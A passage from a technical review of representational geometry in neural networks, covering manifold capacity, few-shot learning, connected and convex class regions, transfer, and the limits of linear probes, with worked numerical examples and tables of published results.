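An anchor point moves when the other classes or their labels change, so Chung and colleagues average over all arrangements. They use a random vector T to represent the combined effect of the other classes on one class, and find the vector V closest to T for which V·S is at least 0 at every point S of the class. The difference between V and T is a multiple of the anchor point, and its average squared length equals 1/α. The shape of the class affects the capacity α only through the condition on V·S. If that condition holds at several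 points, it also holds at every weighted average of them, so a class has the same capacity as its convex hull.

For classes that spread over many dimensions, two numbers give a good approximation. The effective radius R_M is the typical distance of the anchor points from the centre of the class, relative to the distance of that centre from the origin. The effective dimension D_M measures how many directions the anchor points spread across. When R_M√D_M is well above 1,

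α ≈ (1 + 1/R_M²) / D_M

so capacity falls as classes get wider or vary in more directions.

A set of 200 points at distance 0.1 from a centre, in both directions along 100 perpendicular axes, has an effective dimension of only about 2 ln 100 ≈ 9. The solid shape with these points as corners has the same hull and therefore the same capacity, although it is one piece instead of 200. A solid ball of radius 0.1 in 100 dimensions is also one piece without holes, but its effective dimension is 100. A more general version of the approximation gives a capacity of about 1.3 for the 200 points and the solid shape, and about 0.5 for the ball. Chung and colleagues also studied closed curves that wind through D dimensions. When small, these curves also have an effective dimension of roughly 2 ln D, even though each forms a loop.

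In most real tasks, unlike with coin-toss labels, a readout has to pick out one class among many. Chung and colleagues found that capacity can be much higher when only a small fraction f of the classes has the label +1. For classes with a small radius, capacity grows roughly as 1/(f|ln f|) as f shrinks. Classes lose this advantage once f times their squared radius exceeds about 1.

### Capacity through the layers of image networks

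Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, applied the theory to trained image classifiers, including AlexNet and VGG-16. They analysed 50 ImageNet classes at a time and represented each class by a sample of its images. In the pixel input, capacity was about the same as for randomly grouped images. It was about ten times higher by the last layers, and most of the rise occurred near the end of the network.

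In AlexNet, for the images most typical of each class, the effective dimension fell from above 80 to about 20 and the effective radius from above 1.4 to 0.8. We can put these figures into the approximate formula, which ignores correlations between the positions of the classes.

| Effective dimension | Effective radius | Approximate capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.4 | 0.019 |
| 80 | 0.8 | 0.032 |
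| 20 | 1.4 | 0.076 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.128 |

The fall in dimension raises capacity about fourfold, and the fall in radius raises it by a further factor of 1.7. Cohen and colleagues also concluded that dimension matters more. Dimension rose in some intermediate layers before it fell. The improvement depended on training, because a network with random weights improved very little.

The researchers also replaced each class with a solid ball of the same effective radius and dimension, and the balls had nearly the same capacity as the original classes. A ball is a single piece without holes, so this replacement discards any other topology the classes had. The comparison cannot show whether classes with holes tend to have large radii or dimensions, because the researchers matched both.

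Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) report in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* that the margin in ResNets rose about sevenfold from the pixels to the last feature layer. They held the number of classes per dimension fixed at a level that left almost no margin in the early layers.

### When compact classes transfer badly

The original theory assumes infinitely many coordinates and classes. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes a successor called GLUE, short for "Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency", which starts from the classes and labelings in the actual data. It projects the classes onto random subspaces and finds the smallest number of dimensions, N_crit, at which they stay linearly separable at least half the time. Capacity is then P/N_crit. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational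 Geometry Markers*, define each class as the hull of its sampled points and give the formula

N_crit = P·D / (Ψ(1 + 1/R²))

where D and R are again an effective dimension and radius. The new term Ψ, called utility, lies between 0 and 1 and is low when a network has compressed its classes inefficiently.

By this formula, a lower dimension makes the existing classes easier to separate. But Chou and colleagues found that it can make new classes harder to separate. They trained many networks on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies between 88% and 95%, and fitted linear probes for the classes of CIFAR-100. The probes did worse on networks whose original classes had low dimension and utility.

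The researchers then compared older and newer versions of public ImageNet models. For one network, RegNet_X_1.6GF, the newer version was more accurate on ImageNet (79.7% against 77.0%) but had a lower effective dimension (9.2 against 11.4). A probe for types of aircraft scored 23.0% on the newer version and 40.4% on the older one. Across 126 such comparisons, choosing by dimension and utility gave the better version 73% of the time, while choosing by ImageNet accuracy did so only 37% of the time. For ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer, choosing by dimension and utility was right for only one data set in nine. The versions were also trained differently, so the lower dimension may not have caused the worse transfer.

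Researchers have also extended capacity beyond fixed classes. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) covers readouts that return a number, such as an angle. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* tracks the capacity of concepts as a language model reasons through a problem.

### Learning from a few examples

High dimension can also be an advantage when a readout has only a few examples to learn from. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, developed a theory of this case, which Li and colleagues summarise. The readout averages m examples of each class and assigns a new input to the nearer average. Its error rate is H(SNR), the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds a signal-to-noise ratio. If the two classes have equal size and do not vary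 along the line between their centres, the ratio is approximately

SNR = ½ (d/R)² √(Dm)

where d is the distance between the centres and R is the typical distance of a point from its own centre. The dimension D is the participation ratio, which counts the directions that carry most of the variation. Suppose d = R and the readout sees one example per class. With D = 4, the SNR is 1 and the error rate about 16%. With D = 16, the SNR is 2 and the error rate about 2%.

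Few-shot error can fall as dimension grows. A single training example and a new image both differ from the class average, but in a class with many dimensions these differences mostly point in unrelated directions, so they seldom combine to cause an error. Capacity, however, falls with dimension because every point must be on the correct side of the boundary. Few-shot error depends on typical points, so one distant outlier can enlarge the class's hull but barely change the error rate.

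The full formula also includes variation along the line between the centres, which increases the error. Avidan's rotations removed this kind of variation. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) applies the theory to abstract rules in picture puzzles and identifies the same three ways to reduce error: move the centres apart, raise the dimension, and reduce variation along the line between them. Which of these matters most depends on the system. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) found that differences in accuracy followed dimension across most layers of artificial networks, but distance between centres across regions of the human visual cortex.

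Filling a ring can reduce few-shot error. If points on a ring of radius 1 spread evenly over the disc inside it, their mean squared distance from the centre falls from 1 to 0.5, so (d/R)² doubles. But if most of the points remain near the edge, the mean squared distance stays close to 1, even though the hole is gone.

### Counting the points on the wrong side

When two classes overlap, the margin is undefined, but a count of points can replace it. Wei and colleagues' directional score uses the smallest number of competing points in any half-space that contains the whole target class. They prove that the boundary of the best half-space can always touch the target's hull. Filling a hole in the target therefore doesn't change the count, but adding points to the competing class can raise it.

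The score has been applied to a small vision transformer trained on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. In the first block, a search for separating half-spaces confirmed that 6 or 7 classes were separable from all the others before the GELU activation, and 177 after it. From the third block on, it confirmed 177 both before and after. The search can miss a separating half-space, so the true numbers may be higher. A score of 1 also doesn't show how large the margin is, because gaps of 1 and 0.001 both count as complete separation.

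### When a topological change affects the readout

The effect of a topological change depends on the readout and on how the change happens. The table shows the results when new points fill the hole in a ring-shaped class.

| Readout or measure | What it depends on | Effect of filling the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-margin hyperplane | Closest points of the two hulls | None |
| Perceptron mistake bound | Margin and longest representation | None |
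| Manifold capacity | Hulls of all the classes | None |
| Logistic regression and soft-margin machines | Positions and numbers of points, especially near the boundary | Depends on where the new points lie |
| Nearest class average | Class averages | None if the new points have the same average |
| Few-shot error | Averages, and the size and direction of the spread | Usually smaller, because the spread falls |

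Other topological changes can move the hull. Let class A consist of two discs of radius 1 centred at (2, 8) and (2, −8), and let class B be its mirror image across the vertical axis. The margin is 1, the farthest point is about 9.25 from the origin, and the perceptron makes at most 85 mistakes. If a thin straight bridge joins the two discs of each class, β₀ falls from 2 to 1 and the limit stays at 85. If the discs of each class instead slide together until they coincide, at (2, 0) for class A, β₀ also falls to 1, but the limit drops to 9. Most of this drop occurs before the discs meet. When class A's discs are at (2, 1.5) and (2, −1.5), each class is still in two pieces and the limit is already 12.

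## Whether connected or convex classes generalize better

A readout can separate its training sample perfectly and still fail on new members of the same classes. Some researchers expect fewer such failures when each class forms one connected cluster or a convex region. There is fairly good evidence that readouts generalize better when new members of a class lie close to the training examples, but much less evidence that topology itself helps.

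### A cluster missing from the training sample

Suppose class A consists of two discs of radius 1, centred at (4, 0) and (−2, 12), and class B is a disc of radius 1 centred at (−4, 0). The line 2x + y = 0 separates the classes with a margin of about 2.6. But if the training sample covers B and the first disc of A and has no points from the second, the maximum-margin line is x = 0. This readout separates the training sample with a margin of 3 but misclassifies every point of the second disc.

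The failure depends on where the missing disc lies. If its centre were at (4, 12), the line x = 0 would classify the whole disc correctly, although A would still have two pieces. Joining the pieces with a thin bridge would not usually help, because random training points would almost never land on the bridge.

Small samples often miss a cluster. If the second disc holds 5% of class A, a random sample of 25 members misses it about 28% of the time.

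### Hidden subclasses

Labels in real data often cover several distinct groups. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019) give the example of a "lung cancer" label that covers solid and subsolid tumours in both central and peripheral positions. They found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. An overall score can hide these differences because the larger subsets dominate it.

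*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon et al., 2020) measured the same effect in image classifiers. The table gives percent accuracy on all test images and on the subclass with the lowest accuracy.

| Data set | Task | Overall | Worst subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land birds or waterbirds, 95% of them on the matching background | 97.3 | 63.3 |
| U-MNIST | Digits 0–4 or 5–9, with 95% of the 8s removed | 98.7 | 93.9 |
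| CelebA | Blond or not blond, where 6% of the blond faces are men | 95.7 | 40.3 |

These subclasses were rare in training, whereas the second disc was absent, but rarity can be enough to make a readout fail. Sohoni and colleagues constructed pairs of classes in which each class consists of a common cluster and a rare one. When a readout is fitted by regularised logistic regression, its accuracy on the rare clusters approaches zero as their share shrinks towards zero, even though a different line classifies nearly all members of every cluster correctly.

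Accuracy gaps like these imply that the subclasses lie at least partly apart in representation space, because any readout would be equally accurate on two subclasses with the same distribution. But subclasses can lie apart without a gap in accuracy. Each class in U-MNIST combines five different digits, and the network scored at least 93.9% on every digit.

To reduce the gaps, Sohoni and colleagues developed George, a method that clusters the representations of each class, then trains a new network to minimise the average loss on the worst-performing cluster. Accuracy on the worst subclass rose to 76.2% on Waterbirds and 53.7% on CelebA, and overall accuracy fell by less than two points. The improvement shows that a network can classify neglected clusters more accurately if training gives them more weight. It isn't evidence that connected classes generalize better, because the training objective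 doesn't require the clusters to merge.

### Connected batches

Hofer, Graf and colleagues (2020), in *Topologically Densified Distributions*, tried to prevent distant clusters from forming. Their method relies on a property called β-connectedness, where β is a chosen distance. A set of points is β-connected if every link in its minimum spanning tree, the network that joins all the points with the smallest total length, is shorter than β. In terms of persistent homology, joining every pair of points less than β apart merges all the separate pieces into one.

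For example, the points 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line are β-connected for β = 1.5, because every link has length 1. If the last point moves to 5, one link has length 3 and the set is no longer β-connected.

Hofer and colleagues study the probability that b independently drawn members of a class form a β-connected set. If a class is split equally between two clusters more than β apart, a batch of eight is connected less than 1% of the time, because all eight must fall in the same cluster. For a batch of eight to be connected with probability at least 0.9, the smaller cluster could hold at most about 1.3% of the class.

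### Why connected batches concentrate a class

Their main theorem shows that if batches are usually connected, a substantial share of the class must lie near any region that contains some of it.

1. Take a region M, such as a set of small balls around the training examples, and let p be the share of the class inside it. Let q be the share that lies in M or within β of it.
2. Suppose a batch has at least one point in M, at least one point more than β away from M, and no points in between. Any link between the two groups is longer than β, so the batch is not β-connected.
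3. The probability of drawing such a batch is (1 − q + p)^b − p^b − (1 − q)^b. The first term is the probability that no point falls in between. The other two terms remove the batches that lie entirely inside M or entirely beyond the distance β.
4. If batches are β-connected with probability at least c, this probability is at most 1 − c. That rules out small values of q.

For a batch of 8, a share of 0.1 in M and a connection probability of 0.9, the condition is

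(1.1 − q)⁸ − 0.1⁸ − (1 − q)⁸ ≤ 0.1.

At q = 0.2 the left side is about 0.26, which is too large. It falls to 0.1 at q ≈ 0.31, so at least about 31% of the class lies inside M or within β of it. With a connection probability of 0.99, the minimum rises to about 52%.

The theorem also covers larger distances. A chain of links shorter than β needs at least l intermediate points to reach a point more than lβ from M. The case above has l = 1. With l = 2 and the original connection probability of 0.9, at least about 47% of the class lies within 2β of M.

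This concentration helps a readout only if the neighbourhood of M lies on the correct side of the boundary. In the worked case, the readout would then classify at least 31% of the class correctly. This guarantee is weak, but it is a reason to encourage connected batches during training.

### Results on small training sets

Hofer and colleagues turned the idea into a penalty on the 128 coordinates just before the linear readout. They trained image classifiers on batches made up of groups of 16 images, each group from a single class, and added |d − β| to the loss for every link of length d in each group's spanning tree. Every network they compared reached zero training error, so all the readouts separate their training data. The table shows how their test errors, in percent, still differ.

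| Training set | No added penalty | Same-class groups only | Penalty on variance within classes | Same-class groups and connectivity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 250 images | 7.1 | 7.1 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| SVHN, 250 images | 30.1 | 27.5 | 28.4 | 23.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 500 images | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.5 | 36.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 images | 29.5 | 28.9 | 29.0 | 28.8 |

SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers. The comparison favors the first three columns because they show the lowest test error over a grid of settings. For the last column, the researchers chose β on a small validation set and kept the other settings fixed.

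The clearest gain was on SVHN, where the error fell by 6.8 points. Grouping the images accounts for 2.6 of these points and the penalty for the other 4.2. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered the error by 1.5 points with 500 training images. With 1,000 images, it lowered the error by only 0.1 points, which is less than the variation between runs.

Hofer and colleagues point out several limits of the theorem. Its guarantee depends on p, the share of the class near the training examples, and p is usually unknown. If the sample is unrepresentative, p may be too small for the guarantee to be of much use. The neighbourhood of the training examples may also extend across the decision boundary, so the part of the class that the theorem places in that neighbourhood may be on the wrong side.

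A more basic problem is that the theorem concerns the whole class, while the penalty applies only to training images. If the sample contains no points from the disc at (−2, 12), every training batch can be connected even though the class is not. The penalty therefore guarantees nothing about a cluster missing from the sample, which is where connectedness would matter most.

Connectedness partly carried over to test images, though the links were longer there. Hofer and colleagues estimated how many test images lay near reference examples in two CIFAR-10 networks. Test images were more concentrated in the network trained on 1,000 images than in the one trained on 500. But the penalty hardly reduced the error with 1,000 images, so in this pair stronger concentration did not come with a larger reduction in error.

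### Topology or compactness

Hofer and colleagues call their constraint topological, but it depends on a distance, β. If a layer halves all distances, a set that was connected at β = 1 is connected at β = 0.5. Two separate pieces count as connected if the gap between them is small enough, while a single piece with a thin bridge may not count as connected, because hardly any sampled points fall on the bridge. The property therefore depends on how densely a class fills its space at a given scale, which β₀ does not measure.

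Connected batches are also compact to some extent, since eight points joined by links shorter than β are never more than 7β apart. But the penalty does not fix the overall spread. It is zero both for sixteen points that all lie at distance β from one another and for sixteen points in a straight chain with steps of β, although the chain's variance is about 45 times as large.

The experiments give some reason to doubt that compactness alone explains the gain. On all four training sets, directly penalizing the variance within each class helped less than the connectivity penalty. This comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers used same-class groups with the connectivity penalty but not with the variance penalty.

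The theorem requires only short links, so penalising links longer than β would be enough. Hofer and colleagues found that training worked better when they also penalised links shorter than β, which pushes apart points that are too close. They could not explain this formally, but suggested that it preserves useful variation in the training signal. If so, part of the gain comes from keeping a class from becoming too dense, and neither connectedness nor compactness explains that part.

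None of these experiments isolates the effect of topology, which would require comparing connected and disconnected classes with the same margin and spread and a similar density.

A later application has the same difficulty. In *Relative Representations*, García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024) used the penalty in model stitching, which attaches one network's readout to another's representations. To make the two compatible, they describe each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples. In a language task, adding the penalty during fine-tuning improved how well the readout for one language worked on representations from another. They describe the penalty as encouraging clustering within classes. They note that it could be extended to loops and voids, but used only the version for connected pieces.

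### Two measures of convexity

Convexity is a stronger condition than connectedness. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that people represent natural concepts as convex regions, so that anything between two examples of a cat also counts as a cat. Convexity would make it easier to generalize from a few examples. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) tested whether deep networks have similar regions. It used two scores, each averaged over many pairs of inputs that the model assigns to the same class.

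To measure *Euclidean convexity*, they take the representations of two inputs at some layer and place ten equally spaced points on the straight segment between them. They feed these points through the rest of the network. The pair's score is the share of points that receive the same label as the endpoints.

*Graph convexity* is measured on a graph that links each representation to its ten nearest neighbours. The score for two inputs is the share of points along the shortest path between them that have the same label. It is 1 if the inputs are directly linked and 0 if no path joins them.

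Euclidean and graph convexity scores can differ widely. Suppose A's two discs, at (4, 0) and (−2, 12), hold equal numbers of densely sampled points. Under the readout 2x + y = 0, every segment between points of A stays in A's region, so Euclidean convexity is 1. But no graph links cross the gap between the discs, so about half of the pairs have no path between them and graph convexity is about 0.5.

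A class shaped like a ring around a disc of another class gives the opposite result. If the gap between the ring and the disc is wide enough, shortest paths between the ring's points stay in the ring, so its graph convexity is 1, even though many straight segments between those points cross the disc. Graph convexity can therefore show that a class is in several pieces, but not that it has a hole. Tětková and colleagues likewise write on a poster about the work that graph convexity resembles connectivity.

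Euclidean convexity is always 1 in the last layer because a linear readout's decision regions are convex, but graph convexity there was sometimes much lower. Tětková and colleagues suggest that the regions in a model of human activity may contain several disconnected groups of data.

### Convexity before fine-tuning and accuracy after it

Tětková and colleagues studied models pretrained on unlabelled data. They measured convexity for a set of classes in each pretrained model, using labels predicted by a linear probe. Then they fine-tuned the model on those classes, continuing to train its own weights, and recorded how many members of each class it recognised.

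Convexity was well above the level for random labels in all five domains, and fine-tuning generally raised it. Classes that were more convex before fine-tuning also tended to have higher accuracy afterwards. Across a selection of classes from all domains, the correlation was 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity, which accounts for only 5% to 6% of the variation in accuracy.

The supplement to the journal version, *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2025), breaks down the graph convexity result by domain. The last column of the table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy between classes that a straight-line fit explains. The accuracies come from the 2023 version.

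| Domain (model) | Classes | Accuracy with a probe, % | Accuracy after fine-tuning, % | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (data2vec) | 1,000 ImageNet classes | 46.8 | 83.6 | 0.072 |
| Wrist-sensor data (a ResNet) | 4 levels of activity | 72.2 | 77.0 | 0.690 |
| Text (RoBERTa) | 20 newsgroup topics | 60.0 | 68.9 | 0.121 |
| Speech (wav2vec 2.0) | 10 spoken digits | 64.0 | 99.9 | 0.008 |
| Blood cells (I-JEPA) | 8 cell types | 85.3 | 93.5 | 0.183 |

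The highest value, 0.690, comes from only four classes. A straight line fits four points at least this well about one time in six when the two variables are unrelated and normally distributed. The near-zero value for speech isn't strong evidence against the claim either, because accuracy was almost perfect and left little variation to predict. The relationship is weak for the photographs, which provide the most informative test.

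Pooling all domains raises R² to 0.268, but pooling can create a correlation that does not exist within any domain. Random labels give a graph convexity of about 0.25 with four classes and 0.001 with 1,000, so the domains have different baselines, and their accuracies differ for many other reasons. Tětková and colleagues warn against comparing scores across domains.

For the photographs, they also checked whether convexity merely repeats a known measure. Three estimates of a class's dimension were almost uncorrelated with graph convexity (between −0.07 and 0.09), and they correlated with accuracy even more weakly than convexity did. So convexity seems to provide some information that dimension does not.

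A correlation across classes cannot show that convexity causes better learning. A class of distinctive images might be both compact in the pretrained model and easy to learn. The labels come from a probe that is wrong on more than half of the photographs, so the score describes the region the model assigns to a class, which can differ considerably from the class set. Jensen (2025) writes in *Peeking inside AI brains* that designers might explicitly train models to form convex regions if convexity proves a reliable predictor. Such training would also test the causal claim more directly, if researchers compared the models with others of similar margin and spread.

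### Convexity and human judgements of similarity

If convex regions make a network's concepts more like human ones, convexity should correlate with agreement with human judgements of similarity. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková et al., 2024) tested this with an odd-one-out task. People saw three images and picked the one most different from the other two. The network's choice was the image left over after pairing the two with the most similar representations. Random guessing matches the human choice 33% of the time, and people agree with one another 67% of the time.

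The researchers compared this agreement with the graph convexity of 27 broad categories in three kinds of vision transformer, each in two sizes. Agreement and convexity rose together in the first half of the layers, but their correlation was strongly negative in the late layers of fine-tuned models. These correlations come from only six pretrained and six fine-tuned models.

Fine-tuning raised convexity in the last layer of all six models, by 27 percentage points on average. Agreement with people rose by only 0.6 points on average, and the individual results varied.

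| Model | Change in convexity | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| ViT base | +16.0 | +6.6 |
| ViT large | +9.6 | +10.0 |
| BEiT base | +44.3 | +1.3 |
| BEiT large | +51.5 | −0.7 |
| data2vec base | +26.1 | −7.4 |
| data2vec large | +14.1 | −6.4 |

Networks whose categories became much more convex therefore did not reliably move closer to human judgements. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that a classifier may not need to preserve similarities between classes once it can tell the classes apart.

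They also tried the reverse, fitting a matrix and an offset that moved the pretrained models' representations closer to human judgements. Agreement rose by 13.7 points on average, and convexity by 3.1 points, with an increase in five of the six models.

This rise in convexity does not necessarily make the categories easier to separate with a hyperplane. As with the stretched square, multiplying by an invertible matrix can change which points are nearest neighbours without changing which categories a linear readout can separate.

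### When better-separated classes transfer worse

Strong class separation, like the low dimension that Chou and colleagues studied, can be a disadvantage when a new task needs distinctions within the old classes. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine loss functions. They then froze the networks and fitted linear readouts for eight other data sets.

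They measured class separation as 1 − d_within/d_total, where d_within is the average cosine distance between images of the same class and d_total is the average between all images. The separation is 0.5 if these distances are 0.3 and 0.6, and 1 if every class contracts to a point. The table shows four of the losses, with accuracies in percent.

| Loss function | Class separation | ImageNet | Food | CIFAR-100 | Cars |
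|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy (the usual choice) | 0.349 | 77.0 | 74.6 | 76.9 | 60.3 |
| Label smoothing | 0.420 | 77.6 | 72.7 | 75.2 | 54.8 |
| Cosine softmax | 0.641 | 77.9 | 62.0 | 71.3 | 36.7 |
| Squared error | 0.845 | 77.2 | 39.8 | 56.3 | 15.3 |

Cosine softmax did best on ImageNet but scored 23.6 points lower than the usual loss on car models. Across all nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average accuracy on the new tasks was −0.93.

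Changing the loss affects more than class separation, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied only the temperature of cosine softmax. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at about 77.6%, but class separation rose from 0.562 to 0.770 and accuracy at classifying car models fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between losses because ImageNet accuracy stayed about the same. The temperature may still affect other properties of the representations, so the experiment does not fully isolate class separation.

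The disadvantage mostly disappeared when Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on each new task. Average accuracy was then between 85.1% and 86.4% for every loss. The losses had mainly changed the last few layers. Fine-tuning can retrain these layers to recover the lost distinctions, but they stay fixed when the network is frozen.

When the researchers fitted new readouts for the original 1,000 ImageNet classes, using about 40 images per class, networks with greater separation did better. The effect was similar but smaller on a data set of pet breeds, where slightly higher levels of separation gave the best results. Of the 37 breeds, 25 are also ImageNet classes.

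This is consistent with the gains that Hofer and colleagues reported, since they tested their networks on the classes they had trained on. It is also compatible with the convexity result, because Tětková and colleagues measured the convexity of the classes in the new task, whereas Kornblith and colleagues measured the separation of the old classes. A network can have compact regions for the old classes and poorly organised regions for the new ones.

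The findings on transfer say little about topology, because class separation is a ratio of average distances, which Betti numbers do not measure.

Training a representation for one task can also make hidden subclasses harder to find. On CelebA, Sohoni and colleagues looked for blond men by clustering the representations of a network trained to recognise blond hair. In the cluster that matched them best, only about 14% of the images showed blond men. With a large image model trained on broader data, the figure was 93%, and the accuracy of their method, George, on the worst subclass rose from 53.7% to 87.3%. A method that used the true subclass labels reached 89.3%. But on the other data sets, clusters from the network trained on the task itself worked better.

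## What a successful linear probe establishes

If a linear probe separates two samples without error, their convex hulls do not overlap. This is often a weak finding, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a hyperplane can separate almost any two samples of moderate size. Researchers usually want to conclude that the whole class sets are separable, that the network arranges its representations by the property in question, or that it uses the property to produce its output. Each of these stronger conclusions needs further evidence.

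### How many labelings a hyperplane can produce

There are 2ᴺ ways to label N points +1 or −1. Thomas Cover's function counting theorem of 1965 gives the number of these labelings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate in d dimensions:

C(N, d) = 2 Σ (k = 0 to d − 1) binom(N − 1, k)

where binom(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The points must be in *general position*, which means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. Otherwise it makes no difference where they lie. Cover and Efron, in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, credit the underlying geometry to the 19th-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli.

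Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Each separable labeling of the first N points extends to the new point in one or two ways. It extends in two ways if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. A hyperplane constrained to pass through a given point has one dimension fewer to vary in, so this happens for C(N, d − 1) labelings. Therefore C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1), and applying this rule repeatedly gives the formula.

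An offset adds one more adjustable number, so d becomes d + 1. For four points in the plane, no three of them on a line, a linear readout with an offset can produce 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labelings. If the points form a quadrilateral, the two exceptions are the labelings in which opposite corners have the same label and adjacent corners have different labels. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, the two exceptions are the labelings in which the inner point's label differs from the other three.

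The share of separable labelings, C(N, d)/2ᴺ, equals the chance that N − 1 fair coin tosses give at most d − 1 heads. The share is 1 when N is at most d, and one half when N = 2d. In a high-dimensional space, it falls abruptly around N = 2d. With 4,096 dimensions and an offset, so that d = 4,097, a hyperplane can produce about 98% of the labelings of 8,000 points, half of those of 8,194 points, and about 1% of those of 8,400.

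### A thousand activations in 4,096 dimensions

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model whose representations have 4,096 coordinates. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 of its activations, 500 for true statements and 500 for false ones. If they are in general position, some hyperplane separates the two classes for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labelings, because the conditions w·zᵢ = yᵢ are 1,000 independent equations in 4,096 unknowns, which have a solution whatever the labels yᵢ are. The researcher could assign the labels by tossing a coin and still find a probe with no training errors, much as a large network can memorize random labels.

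Real activations are probably almost always in general position, if only because of small irregularities, but most of their variation lies in far fewer directions than the space has dimensions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports an effective dimension below 100 out of 8,192 for truth data in Llama-3.3-70B. A hyperplane that fits random labels then has to rely on tiny differences between activations. Its margin is therefore small, and a probe with a strong penalty on large weights may not find it.

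*Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) also defines a new point as ambiguous if one hyperplane that separates the sample puts it in class A and another puts it in class B. For a readout with an offset, a new point is ambiguous for a share C(N, d)/C(N, d + 1) of the separable labelings. With 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions the share is 1, so the sample does not determine the label of any new point in general position. Once N is well above 2d, the share is about d/(N − d), which falls to 10% at about 45,000 activations.

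Cover pointed out that this holds for labels assigned at random. Real classes tend to bunch together, and training tends to place the hyperplane in the middle of the gap, so a probe can do well with far fewer examples, though only testing it on new examples can show that it does. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, a probe would have less than one chance in a thousand of getting even 550 of 1,000 held-out activations right. The hyperplane of a probe that gets 950 right therefore puts most of each class set on the correct side, at least for inputs from the same source. Even a perfect score on 1,000 would not prove that the full class sets are separable, because a probe with an error rate of 0.3% would get one about one time in 20.

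### Decoding, organization and use

Researchers use successful probes to support three different claims.

- **Decoding:** a linear readout can recover the property from the representation.
- **Organization:** the network arranges its representations by the property, following one rule that holds across contexts.
- **Use:** later layers rely on the property to produce the output.

High accuracy on held-out data shows that the probe can decode the class from the representation for that kind of data, but not that the network uses the direction the probe reads. Suppose a representation has two coordinates that are exact copies of each other, and the network's own readout gives the second a weight of zero. A probe that reads only the second coordinate is as accurate as the network, yet deleting that coordinate would not change any of the network's outputs.

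Organization is harder to test, because a property can be decodable as a by-product of something else. For example, if the representation identifies the word, a probe for parts of speech might only learn each word's usual part of speech, such as noun for "table".

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this kind of memorization. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word occurs, and trained a probe to predict these tags. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorizing the tag for each word. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this *control task*. The results below, in percent, are for ELMo, a language model from 2018.

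| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the one with a hidden layer could have got most of its score by memorizing words. The linear probe also memorized a good deal. It could do so because all occurrences of a word share a tag and presumably lie fairly close together. With about a thousand coordinates, it could not have fitted an independent random binary label for each of the 950,000 word occurrences in the training text.

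Selectivity measures how much a probe can memorize, which may differ from how much it memorized on the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task does not resemble language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution to that task is pure memorization.

Researchers still use control tasks, often designed to rule out a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's reasoning will yield the answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position.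 All 50 real probes had a higher AUROC than their controls. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The mean advantage was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Another approach is to compare a probe with classifiers that see only the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) does this for probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe got all three parts of the label right 60.5% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for the text classifiers. The network had therefore made information linearly decodable that was hard to get from the words alone.

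### Description length

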